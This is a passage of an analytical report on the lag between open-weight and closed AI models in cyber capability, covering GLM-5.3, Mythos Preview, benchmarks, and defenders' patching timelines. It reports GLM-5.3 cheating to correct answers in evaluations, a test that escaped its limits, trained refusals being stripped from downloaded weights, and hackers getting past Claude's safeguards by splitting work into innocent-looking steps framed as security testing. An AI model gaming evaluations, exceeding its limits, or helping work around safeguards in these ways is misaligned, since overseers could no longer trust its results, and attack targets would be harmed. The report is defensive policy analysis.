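| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available, from January 2026 | Overall index | 4 months (6 under the strict rule) |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

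### Why the estimates disagree

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than it was overall. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 instead put open models further behind in cyber, at six to seven months, than overall, at four months. The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI's cyber index gives more weight to building exploits, where Mythos Preview had its largest lead, while CAISI's cyber scale also includes hacking puzzles and older benchmarks. The choice of test can also change which closed model scores higher. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 solved 70.5 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles and Mythos Preview solved 65.6 per cent, but on ExploitBench GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 57.2 per cent.

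A single test can also imply a different lag than an index does. The index's lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3, released in August, level with the leading models of January or February 2026, before Mythos Preview was public. But on Anthropic's own test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, which implies a lag of about five months.

Lags tend to be longer on long tasks than on short ones, perhaps because small differences in reliability compound. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has to get every one right. A model that succeeds at each step 99 per cent of the time finishes the attack 72 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent per step it finishes 38 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it finishes 19 per cent of the time. The three models would score almost the same on a test of single steps.

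This account is incomplete, because the steps in a real attack are not equally hard. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of AISI's simulation and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to stick to a long plan. The difference matters for misuse because a skilled criminal can take over the planning and use the model for individual steps, so the four-month lag on short tasks is the relevant one. Someone who can't hack at all needs a model that can carry out the whole attack, and will probably wait longer for one. However, AISI regards its results from network simulations as weaker evidence, since it has far fewer simulations than short tasks.

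An open model may do better on a public benchmark than on similar work elsewhere because its developer trained it on the benchmark, deliberately or by accident. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software problems, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 at 81.0, a gap of about 6 points. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0, a gap of 36 points. The tests measure different skills, so we can't attribute all of the difference between these gaps to leaked answers. On an uncontaminated test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 was also well below Claude Opus 4.6, which was already four months old. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind.

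Epoch AI also thinks open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. Consistent with this, open models were about seven months behind on one of Epoch AI's own tests, in which models reason about photographs of IKEA furniture at various stages of assembly. Few developers are likely to have trained for this task.

A model can also get the right answer by breaking the rules. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, found GLM-5.3 had done this in some of its evaluations. A tester who counts such answers as successes will overestimate the model's ability and make the lag look shorter. Tests that have become too easy also make the lag look shorter. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,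 CAISI gave GLM-5.2 91.4 per cent and Mythos Preview 92.9 per cent, a difference within the margin of error, even though Mythos Preview was far better at hacking.

Scores also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. But when it repeated its short-task comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens per attempt, the open models still matched the same closed ones. CAISI's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July 8 report, with a margin of 0.9, but 24 per cent in the joint assessment of Kimi K3 two weeks later. A stated margin usually covers chance variation between runs, not changes in the set-up.

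Refusals are a particular problem when testers compare closed models with open ones. CAISI switched off the filters around the American models for its capability tests, but outside researchers usually have to test the public version. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often. The open model GLM-5.2 refused nothing. If a tester counted each refusal as a failure, the closed model would look less capable than it is, and an open model would seem to have caught up only because it refused less often.

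SaferAI found GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both biology and cyber, but this estimate is much rougher than the others. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions and scored how willing it was to answer and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. So there is no good estimate in months for biology, and a lag measured on general models would not cover the small specialized tools that may matter most in biology.

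### Release dates and finished models

A release date is easy to look up, but it is not the date on which a capability first existed. A developer may test a finished model for months before anyone outside can use it. If the closed developer holds its model for h_C months after finishing it, and the open developer holds its own for h_O months, the time between the two finished models is

L + h_C − h_O

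where L is the lag between release dates. Suppose L is four months, the closed developer tested its model for three months, and the open developer published after two weeks. Then the open developer was really six and a half months behind.

Restricted models make the lag harder to measure because it is unclear what counts as their release. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but never offered it to the public. Epoch AI includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and lists missing closed models as one reason its estimate of the lag may be too low. A missing model affects the lag in months only if it was the first to reach the level that the open model has now reached. Leaving out Mythos Preview therefore doesn't affect a comparison between DeepSeek V4 Pro and models from 2025, but it would greatly change the measured lag for the first open model to equal Mythos Preview.

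The date to use depends on who is measuring the lead. Someone comparing research progress should use the dates developers finished their models. A hospital should count from the day it, or a company that protects it, could first use the better model, because it could do little with the capability before then.

### From months to capability

Four months may be a small gap or a large one, depending on how fast the leaders are moving. Researchers often describe a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, meaning how long they would take a human expert. If that length doubles every d months, a lag of L months means that the leader can handle tasks longer by a factor of

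2^(L/d)

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take an expert, was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the best closed model can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long (2^(4/4.7)) as an open model four months behind, and about 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind. If the closed model's limit is 20 hours, the open model's would be about 11 hours with a four-month lag and 7 hours with a seven-month lag.

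Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded that trend, so the real factors may be larger. If the doubling time fell to three months, the same lags would give factors of 2.5 and 5. The formula assumes steady growth, so it can greatly underestimate the gap after a sudden jump by the leader.

The gap between open and closed models may not matter to an attacker. If breaking into a badly protected clinic takes an expert five hours, an open model that can manage tasks that take an expert seven hours is good enough, even if a closed model can manage 20-hour tasks.

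The formula also shows how the gap can grow while the lag shrinks. If open models are eight months behind and task length doubles every eight months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If a year later open models are only six months behind but task length doubles every four months, the factor is 2.8. Followers then reach each level sooner after the leader, but defenders with the best model have a bigger advantage at any given moment.

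### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's results suggest that open models' lag is shrinking, from six to ten months for most of 2025 to between four and seven in 2026. But the two ranges overlap, and the newer one comes from only two open models. Epoch AI's overall estimate rose slightly, from an average of three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while the gap on its index grew from about 7 points to 8. That change is too small to mean much, since Epoch AI's choice of matching rule makes a difference of two months. CAISI's overall figures fall from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but these models come from different companies, and one good release is enough to produce such a fall. Open models have probably caught up somewhat in cyber since 2025, but there is no trend steady enough to extend safely into next year.

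Past lags are an especially poor guide when the leader has just jumped ahead. The open models in AISI's July study matched closed models from before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI says its result does not predict whether later open models will repeat those jumps. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits. If open models had stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. GLM-5.3 came close on Anthropic's test in less than half that time. Applying the usual lag of four to seven months would have given a better forecast, but there was no good reason to expect that beforehand.

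The lag also depends on what a few companies decide to publish. Between April and August 2026, the strongest open-weight cyber models came from three developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot. They may not always release the weights of their best models. Z.ai, whose 2025 revenue CAISI puts at $105 million, became a public company in January, so it has shareholders and a reason to charge for access. Alibaba publishes the weights of some of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. If the other three offered their strongest models only through an API, the lag to the first downloadable model would grow even if their research did not slow down.

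## Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, from restricted release to open weights

Defenders had a little under five months between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the day anyone could download a model with similar skill at building exploits. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, which puts their release at about August 28. The last column of the table counts the days since Anthropic's announcement.

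| Date in 2026 | Event | Days |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and restricts it to chosen defenders | 0 |
| April 30 | AISI publishes its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 23 |
| June 16 | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 | 70 |
| August 14 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 | 129 |
| About August 28 | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |
| September 17 | CAISI publishes its assessment of GLM-5.3 | 163 |
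| September 29 | Anthropic publishes its analysis of GLM-5.3 | 175 |

The 143 days equal 4.7 months. CAISI published its assessment about three weeks after the weights were released, and Anthropic published its own about a month after the release, so neither could have affected the decision to release them.

### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai described the delay as a precaution. According to Axios, it warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company needed two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. It also trained the model to reject malicious tasks while still helping with bug fixes, security teaching and authorized tests.

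Trained refusals are the only safeguard that comes with the downloaded model, and they turned out to be removable. Kumari reports that several developers released modified versions within days of the launch.

Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. A partner that found a flaw on the first day had to report it, and the maintainer had to write a patch and get users to install it, all before August 28. Anthropic's restriction gave its partners about ten times as long. Z.ai's delay was more useful as a last check, because the company could still have withheld the weights if its partners had found the model more dangerous than expected.

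Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools, and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. This is a fair complaint, as Hugging Face's trouble with commercial filters in July showed, but publishing the weights gives attackers the same tools on the same day.

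*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded on August 17 by warning about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the best available. The article also reports that Z.ai released a model with 320 billion weights under the MIT license, which lets anyone use, alter and sell it. This is apparently the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, since the *GLM-5.3* model card lists 753 billion weights for the main model.

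At one byte per weight, the main model takes up 753 gigabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running it at a workable speed takes an enormous amount of computing power. Many hobbyists can't do this, but a criminal group can rent servers. The model's download page lists 37 compressed versions, which need less memory, and shows about 410,000 downloads in one month. The number of people who have the model may be higher or lower, since one automated system may download the files many times and one person may pass copies to others.

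### Forecasts and outcome

Anthropic estimated that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to build a comparable model, which made October 7 the earliest expected date. The estimate was too long. OpenAI had a comparable model within weeks, and Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about 40 days before October 7. An organization that planned to finish its repairs by October 7 would have finished more than a month after criminals could download the model.

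Jie Tang's forecast for Z.ai, made in June, was an open model to rival Fable, which is newer than Mythos Preview, before the end of the year. Z.ai's own figures show how close GLM-5.3 had come by August:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.9% | 69.7% |
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench (progress towards browser exploits) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
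| ExploitGym, 2 hours (working exploits, 869 tasks) | 105 solved | 181 solved |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours (working exploits, 869 tasks) | 130 solved | 247 solved |

By these figures, Tang was already right about triggering known bugs and nearly right about programming, but far from right about building exploits. Fable's lead on ExploitGym grew when both models had more time. The lead may also be larger than the table shows, because Z.ai lists Fable 5 with its "fallback", which sends some requests to a weaker Anthropic model.

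So GLM-5.3 came close to Anthropic's April model at building exploits when Anthropic's June model was already clearly better at it.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. Each model made 410 attempts to build a complete exploit, which works out at ten for each of the benchmark's 41 browser flaws. GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times and Mythos Preview 56 times, or 12.2 and 13.7 per cent. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be

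√(2 × 0.13 × 0.87 / 410) ≈ 2.3 percentage points

The measured gap of 1.5 points is smaller than that, so chance could easily have produced it. But the test doesn't show that the models are equal, because the result is also consistent with a true gap of 6 points in Mythos Preview's favor. The real uncertainty is even greater, since repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

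The totals also don't measure how many different flaws each model could exploit. A model with 50 successes could have exploited 5 flaws on all ten attempts at each, or 25 flaws on two attempts out of ten. The second model would be much more useful to an attacker, who can try again after a failure.

The two models' partial-credit scores are about as close as Anthropic's counts. Z.ai reported 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had earlier scored Mythos Preview at 57.2 per cent, though they used different set-ups.

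Anthropic's internal Binary Exploitation benchmark requires a *full control-flow hijack*, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next. GLM-5.3 achieved this on 4 per cent of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Tom's Hardware reports 6 per cent for Mythos Preview and zero for two other open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. If Anthropic gave every model the same 100 tasks, Mythos Preview solved only two more than GLM-5.3, which is very weak evidence that it is better. The zeros are slightly stronger evidence of a difference. A model with a true success rate of 4 per cent would fail all 100 tasks with a probability of 0.96^100, or about 1.7 per cent, so GLM-5.3 was probably better than the other two open-weight models.

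Models' training data may include old flaws and their fixes, so Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for new ones. In one session, the model found several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a visitor's computer. The model worked for most of a day and needed less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and the software of network devices. Anthropic reported the browser flaws to its maintainer and was reviewing the others for disclosure.

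The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash produced a working exploit that may be more useful to criminals. A security researcher gave it public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and the model combined them to attack computers with ARM64 processors. This took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. But the researcher chose the two flaws and could presumably tell when the model was going wrong. A beginner might spend much longer and still fail.

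Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack, using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. In each, a model has to choose a route through a simulated network, complete steps that depend on each other and recover from failures. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once and refused none. In those three, it started from a foothold in one application, reached internal services, built new connections through the network and coordinated several machines. It also wrote and repaired its own tools for extracting data.

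This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but closed models have done much better. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment. *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, from the Swedish outlet Realtid, reports twelve of twelve for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The tests were not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable, but different scenarios are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

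In a separate experiment, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, but an attacker usually can't do this with a real target. Irregular has seen closed models use remembered code too, so comparisons with them don't necessarily favor GLM-5.3. Tests that use public code should therefore be interpreted carefully, and the new browser flaws are better evidence of real skill than the benchmark scores.

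### What "comparable" means

The evidence supports a narrow claim, that GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits on two of Anthropic's tests. It doesn't show that GLM-5.3 could carry out a whole attack as reliably, and Irregular's results suggest that it was well behind the best closed models of the autumn. CAISI's overall estimate is consistent with this. Kumari reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, which included models that only vetted users could reach. (Barry, using a different set of tests, estimated six to seven months.)

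Anthropic has interests on both sides of this comparison. It sells closed models and was considering a stock market listing, so it would gain if customers thought less of a cheap Chinese competitor. But it also argues for government testing of capable models and for safeguards on those with advanced cyber abilities, and that argument is stronger if GLM-5.3 looks dangerous. Its conclusions therefore deserve more skepticism than its counts, which Z.ai's own scores and CAISI's assessment both support. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the abilities available to malicious actors. That is a judgment about what attackers could do, and it needs separate evidence about what they have done.

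### Whether harm followed

*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reconsidered an argument Lambert had made a few weeks earlier in his newsletter, Interconnects AI, that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine". He argued that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold of ability, and that more than a month after Z.ai released the weights there was little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents if Mythos had leaked, but thought this would have sped up an existing trend rather than caused a sudden jump in risk.

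Lambert was answering warnings from April. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos, because attackers would have new flaws to exploit in essentially all software. Anthropic had written that such abilities would soon spread and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

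Lambert said that people who warn about open weights had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cripple essential systems. The statements he quotes are not that specific. Wiblin and Mowshowitz were talking about Mythos in April, when almost no defender had used anything like it, and Anthropic gave neither a date nor an amount of damage. A quiet September is evidence against the idea that any open model of this kind causes immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence against what Wiblin, Mowshowitz and Anthropic claimed.

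A run of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". It included the PHP2Shell flaw and another in GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Reports of hacks also increased. On October 29, TechCrunch reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had paused withdrawals because hackers were suspected of stealing billions. The Wall Street Journal reported that the people who respond to cyberattacks were under strain.

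On October 30, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how the world maintains software. He still saw a difference between public infrastructure going down and technology companies working extra hard to keep people safe, and thought only the latter was happening.

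People often discuss these events together, but they are evidence of different things:

| Event | What happened | AI model involved |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of them successful | Claude, a closed model |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Break-in during a test that escaped its limits | OpenAI's closed models |
| PHP2Shell and GitLab, October 2026 | Disclosure of serious flaws | None named by Lambert |
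| Binance, October 2026 | Suspected theft | None named by Lambert |

A wave of disclosed flaws may be good news, because defenders who search their software with better models will find and disclose more of them. We would expect such a wave even if no criminal had used GLM-5.3. We can't tell from the disclosures alone whether defenders found these flaws before attackers did. The suspected theft at Binance is closer to evidence of harm, but Lambert points out that cryptocurrency companies have a very long history of hacks, and nothing in his account connects the theft to an open-weight model, or to AI at all.

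The clearest cases of AI attacks involved closed models, partly because the developers could detect them. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code and traced it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) reports that the group got around Claude's safeguards by splitting the work into small, innocent-looking steps and calling it routine security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic investigated for ten days and warned the victims. If the group had run downloaded weights on its own servers, Anthropic would have had no records to investigate.

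This makes the lack of a known GLM-5.3 attack weak evidence that none took place. Suppose criminals carry out 20 attacks with an open model, and investigators have a 5 per cent chance of tracing each one to it. They would trace none of the 20 with a probability of

0.95^20 ≈ 36%

If a closed developer had a 50 per cent chance of tracing each attack through its records, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million. But people would notice hospitals or power grids failing across a country even if nobody could trace the model. So Lambert's observation is fairly strong evidence that GLM-5.3 had not caused a catastrophe by the end of October, roughly two months after its release, but much weaker evidence that ordinary cybercrime had not increased.

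Ordinary crime may be the better place to look for harm. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, so a private AI that helps with many tasks could change it more than one that is brilliant at writing exploits. He describes criminals managing teams of hacking agents that break into a network, stay there and spread, with the humans checking in only occasionally. Saxe was writing about GLM-5.2, which was poor at building exploits. If he is right, the increase in harm could have started in June, and comparing the months before and after GLM-5.3's release would miss part of it.

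Another problem with Lambert's claim about April is that defenders were better prepared when GLM-5.3 came out, after Glasswing's months of searching for flaws. The absence of a disaster in September could mean that the ability was never as dangerous as people feared, or that Glasswing's head start worked. We can't tell which, because we can't observe what would have happened without the head start.

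An open release in April would probably have been worse than what happened, though the evidence doesn't show how much worse. Lambert, who says his view was closer to the idea that open models provide balance, could reply that it would also have given the model to thousands of defenders outside Glasswing. But those defenders would have started on the same day as the attackers, with all of the flaws still unpatched.

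In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) forecast on April 28 that attackers would make more use of known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months. This forecast is easier to test than the warnings of disaster. GLM-5.3-Flash makes this kind of attack cheaper. Attackers could learn where to look from each disclosure in October, and in Anthropic's test about $20 of computing was enough to turn public information into an exploit. The first victims would probably be organizations that are slow to install patches, and their break-ins would look much like the ones they already suffer.

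## What defenders can do before the capability spreads

The harm an organization suffers from slow patching depends partly on what its software suppliers did before criminals could download GLM-5.3. Z.ai published the model's weights on August 25, three days earlier than its schedule implied, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. Suppliers therefore had 140 days from the Mythos announcement.

### The adaptation buffer

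In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that society should use the adaptation buffer, the period before an ability spreads, to prepare for what bad actors will soon be able to do with it. She accepts most of the case for strict controls. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack essential infrastructure or release new bioweapons, that somebody will probably try, and that one attack could kill thousands or millions of people. But she thinks it is a mistake to respond as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed, by trying to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

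Her objection depends on what a policy is trying to limit. If a government wants to limit the most advanced AI of the day, it can watch the few developers with enormous computing clusters. Limiting a fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack the American power grid, means watching more people every year, because the cost of building a model with that ability keeps falling. Toner says a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

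She compares this with an imaginary world in which bomb-makers need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. They would intrude on far more people and still miss more bombs.

Toner does want some delay, and she supports the current practice in which developers keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. A restricted launch like that of Mythos Preview fits her proposal, provided that people use the time to prepare. She also proposes forecasting dangerous abilities so that defenders can start preparing before any model has them.

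She doesn't claim that this will be enough. If AI improves very quickly, society may face several new threats at once, and she is pessimistic about how we would fare. Even with a single threat, the buffer may be too short or the defenses too hard to build. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. (Semgrep's tests, in which better software tripled GPT-5.5's score, suggest how this might happen.) Her argument covers misuse by people, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control.

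### Reducing harm at a given level of spread

Bernardi and colleagues group the measures society can take to reduce harm once a capability has spread by whether they come before the use of the AI, before the initial harm or before the wider impact.

Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses a model to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its systems and sell what he finds. *Avoidance* means making the attempt harder or riskier. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can credibly threaten punishment. *Defense* means making the attempt fail, for instance by training staff to recognize such emails and letting very few of them open sensitive files. *Remedy* means limiting the damage after the criminal gets in. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer cannot trust the stolen ones.

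One can write the expected damage as

expected damage = n × p × d

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that each succeeds, and *d* is the average damage from a success. Avoidance lowers n, defense lowers p and remedy lowers d. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts, 2 per cent succeed, and each success costs $500,000, for a total of $10 million. Halving all three numbers reduces the total to $1.25 million, although no single measure did better than half.

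The table gives examples from Bernardi and colleagues for attacks on essential infrastructure, and fits Toner's suggestions for biology into the same scheme.

| | Cyberattacks on infrastructure | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | International justice agreements, better detection of intrusions | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Defense | AI-assisted cyber defense, networks for sharing information | Broad vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment |
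| Remedy | Compensation, spare capacity, rapid repair plans | Early detection of outbreaks, fast production of treatments |

Toner says she is not an expert in either field and that her lists are only sketches, but much of the work on them doesn't require AI, let alone access to the best model. For example, a water company can plan how to run its pumps by hand even if Anthropic hasn't approved it as a partner.

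### One flaw, from discovery to installation

Most of the defensive effort in 2026 went into finding and fixing software flaws. A fix protects people only after it has gone through five stages.

The first step is discovery, which now takes a model hours. Anthropic or a security firm it hires then checks the finding by reproducing the problem, reassessing how serious it is and looking for an existing fix, and writes a detailed report for the software's maintainers. The maintainers write a patch, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws that Mythos Preview had found by May. They then have to release it. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found a median of 19 days between a public fix and the release that contained it, based on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. Finally, users have to install the new version. In a browser this takes a restart, but a company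 may first have to test the update and find a time to take its systems offline. According to the same study, flaws in business software typically take many weeks or months to fix.

If L is the lag before criminals get the capability, the useful time is

U = L − (t_discovery + t_checking + t_repair + t_release + t_installation)

U is the number of days defenders can keep finding flaws and still get every fix installed before the deadline. The table applies this to the 140 days between the Mythos announcement and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In the first two columns, the 14 days for repair and 19 for release are the measured figures above. The other durations are assumptions.

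| Stage (days) | Browser | Company software | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Checking | 7 | 30 | 60 |
| Repair | 14 | 14 | 45 |
| Release | 19 | 19 | 30 |
| Installation | 7 | 60 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 124 | 196 |
| Useful time out of 140 days | 92 | 16 | −56 |

On these assumptions, the browser's developers could keep finding flaws for three months and still protect their users in time. The developers of the company software would have only 16 days. Users of the volunteer project would remain exposed for eight weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, even if somebody found the flaw on the day of the Mythos announcement. The result for company software depends heavily on the lag, which AISI puts at four to seven months. With a seven-month lag, its developers would have about 89 days. With a four-month lag, even a fix for a flaw found on the day of the announcement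 would reach users about two days too late.

The two-week average for repairs is probably too low. By May 22, when Anthropic published the average, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. If the average covers only those 75, it leaves out the slower repairs, which were not yet finished.

AI speeds up installation least. An AI agent can help test an update, but a hospital still has to stop using a machine before anyone can update it. Making discovery instant would save one day. If AI also did all the checking and repair of company software instantly, 79 of the 124 days would remain. Halving the installation time would save 30 days, as much as eliminating checking.

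Faster discovery can slow the later stages, because people have a longer queue to work through. Anthropic reported that several maintainers were short of time, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly so that they had time to design patches. Companies that install the patches also have more to test. One Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual.

### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

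After a month, Anthropic and its chosen partners in Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, by Anthropic's count. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which handles a large part of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's update does not include the number of the 10,000 flaws that the partners fixed.

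The figures are better for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's public count on May 22, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on November 2.

| Open-source flaws | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
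| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a patch | 6% | 12% |

In those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about 3 patches a day, so the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers were clearly falling behind, even though they will dismiss some of these flaws as harmless or duplicates and may have already fixed others without announcing it.

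Anthropic also publishes a ledger of individual findings, which shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 217 fixes in the ledger on November 2. That was only 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic's total findings had grown by almost 12,000 to 37,966. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which gives about 0.6 per cent. That comparison is unfair to the maintainers, because most of the findings had not reached them. The ledger also seems incomplete. VulnCheck has traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic, so the dashboard's count of 629 patches is probably more accurate.

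In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that almost none of the flaws had patches, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic had already said, in the update he was criticizing, that publishing the details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. That is a good reason to withhold the details, but Anthropic could still publish how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed.

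Well-staffed teams did much better. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product, which ran a weaker public model, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to these companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

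Checking possible flaws was also a bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in six months the company found over 29,000 possible flaws but could review only about 6,000 by hand. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two years. So in October it launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports straight to maintainers who want them, without human review. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) says Anthropic had already sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them.

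Whether this saves time depends on how good the reports are. In a test of an early version, professional testers reviewed 97 serious findings and judged 85 good enough to report, 11 genuine but already known, and one invalid, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, whose encryption software is widely used, said the reports were as good as those from people and sometimes better. He particularly liked reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm those immediately.

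The maintainer of curl, a program for transferring data, had a worse experience. He rejected 19 of the first 34 reports he assessed because they did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as minor and left nine undecided, by VulnCheck's count. The disagreement may arise because projects differ in what they treat as a security problem, since a bug that only a trusted user can trigger may be harmless. Anthropic concedes that its reports can be wrong about a project's security assumptions or overstate how serious a flaw is. Somebody who knows the project has to read every report, and OSS Scanner moves that work from Anthropic to the maintainers.

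VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws, and concluded that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect a low number if defenders had found the flaws first, which was the purpose of the project.

### Published fixes as clues for attackers

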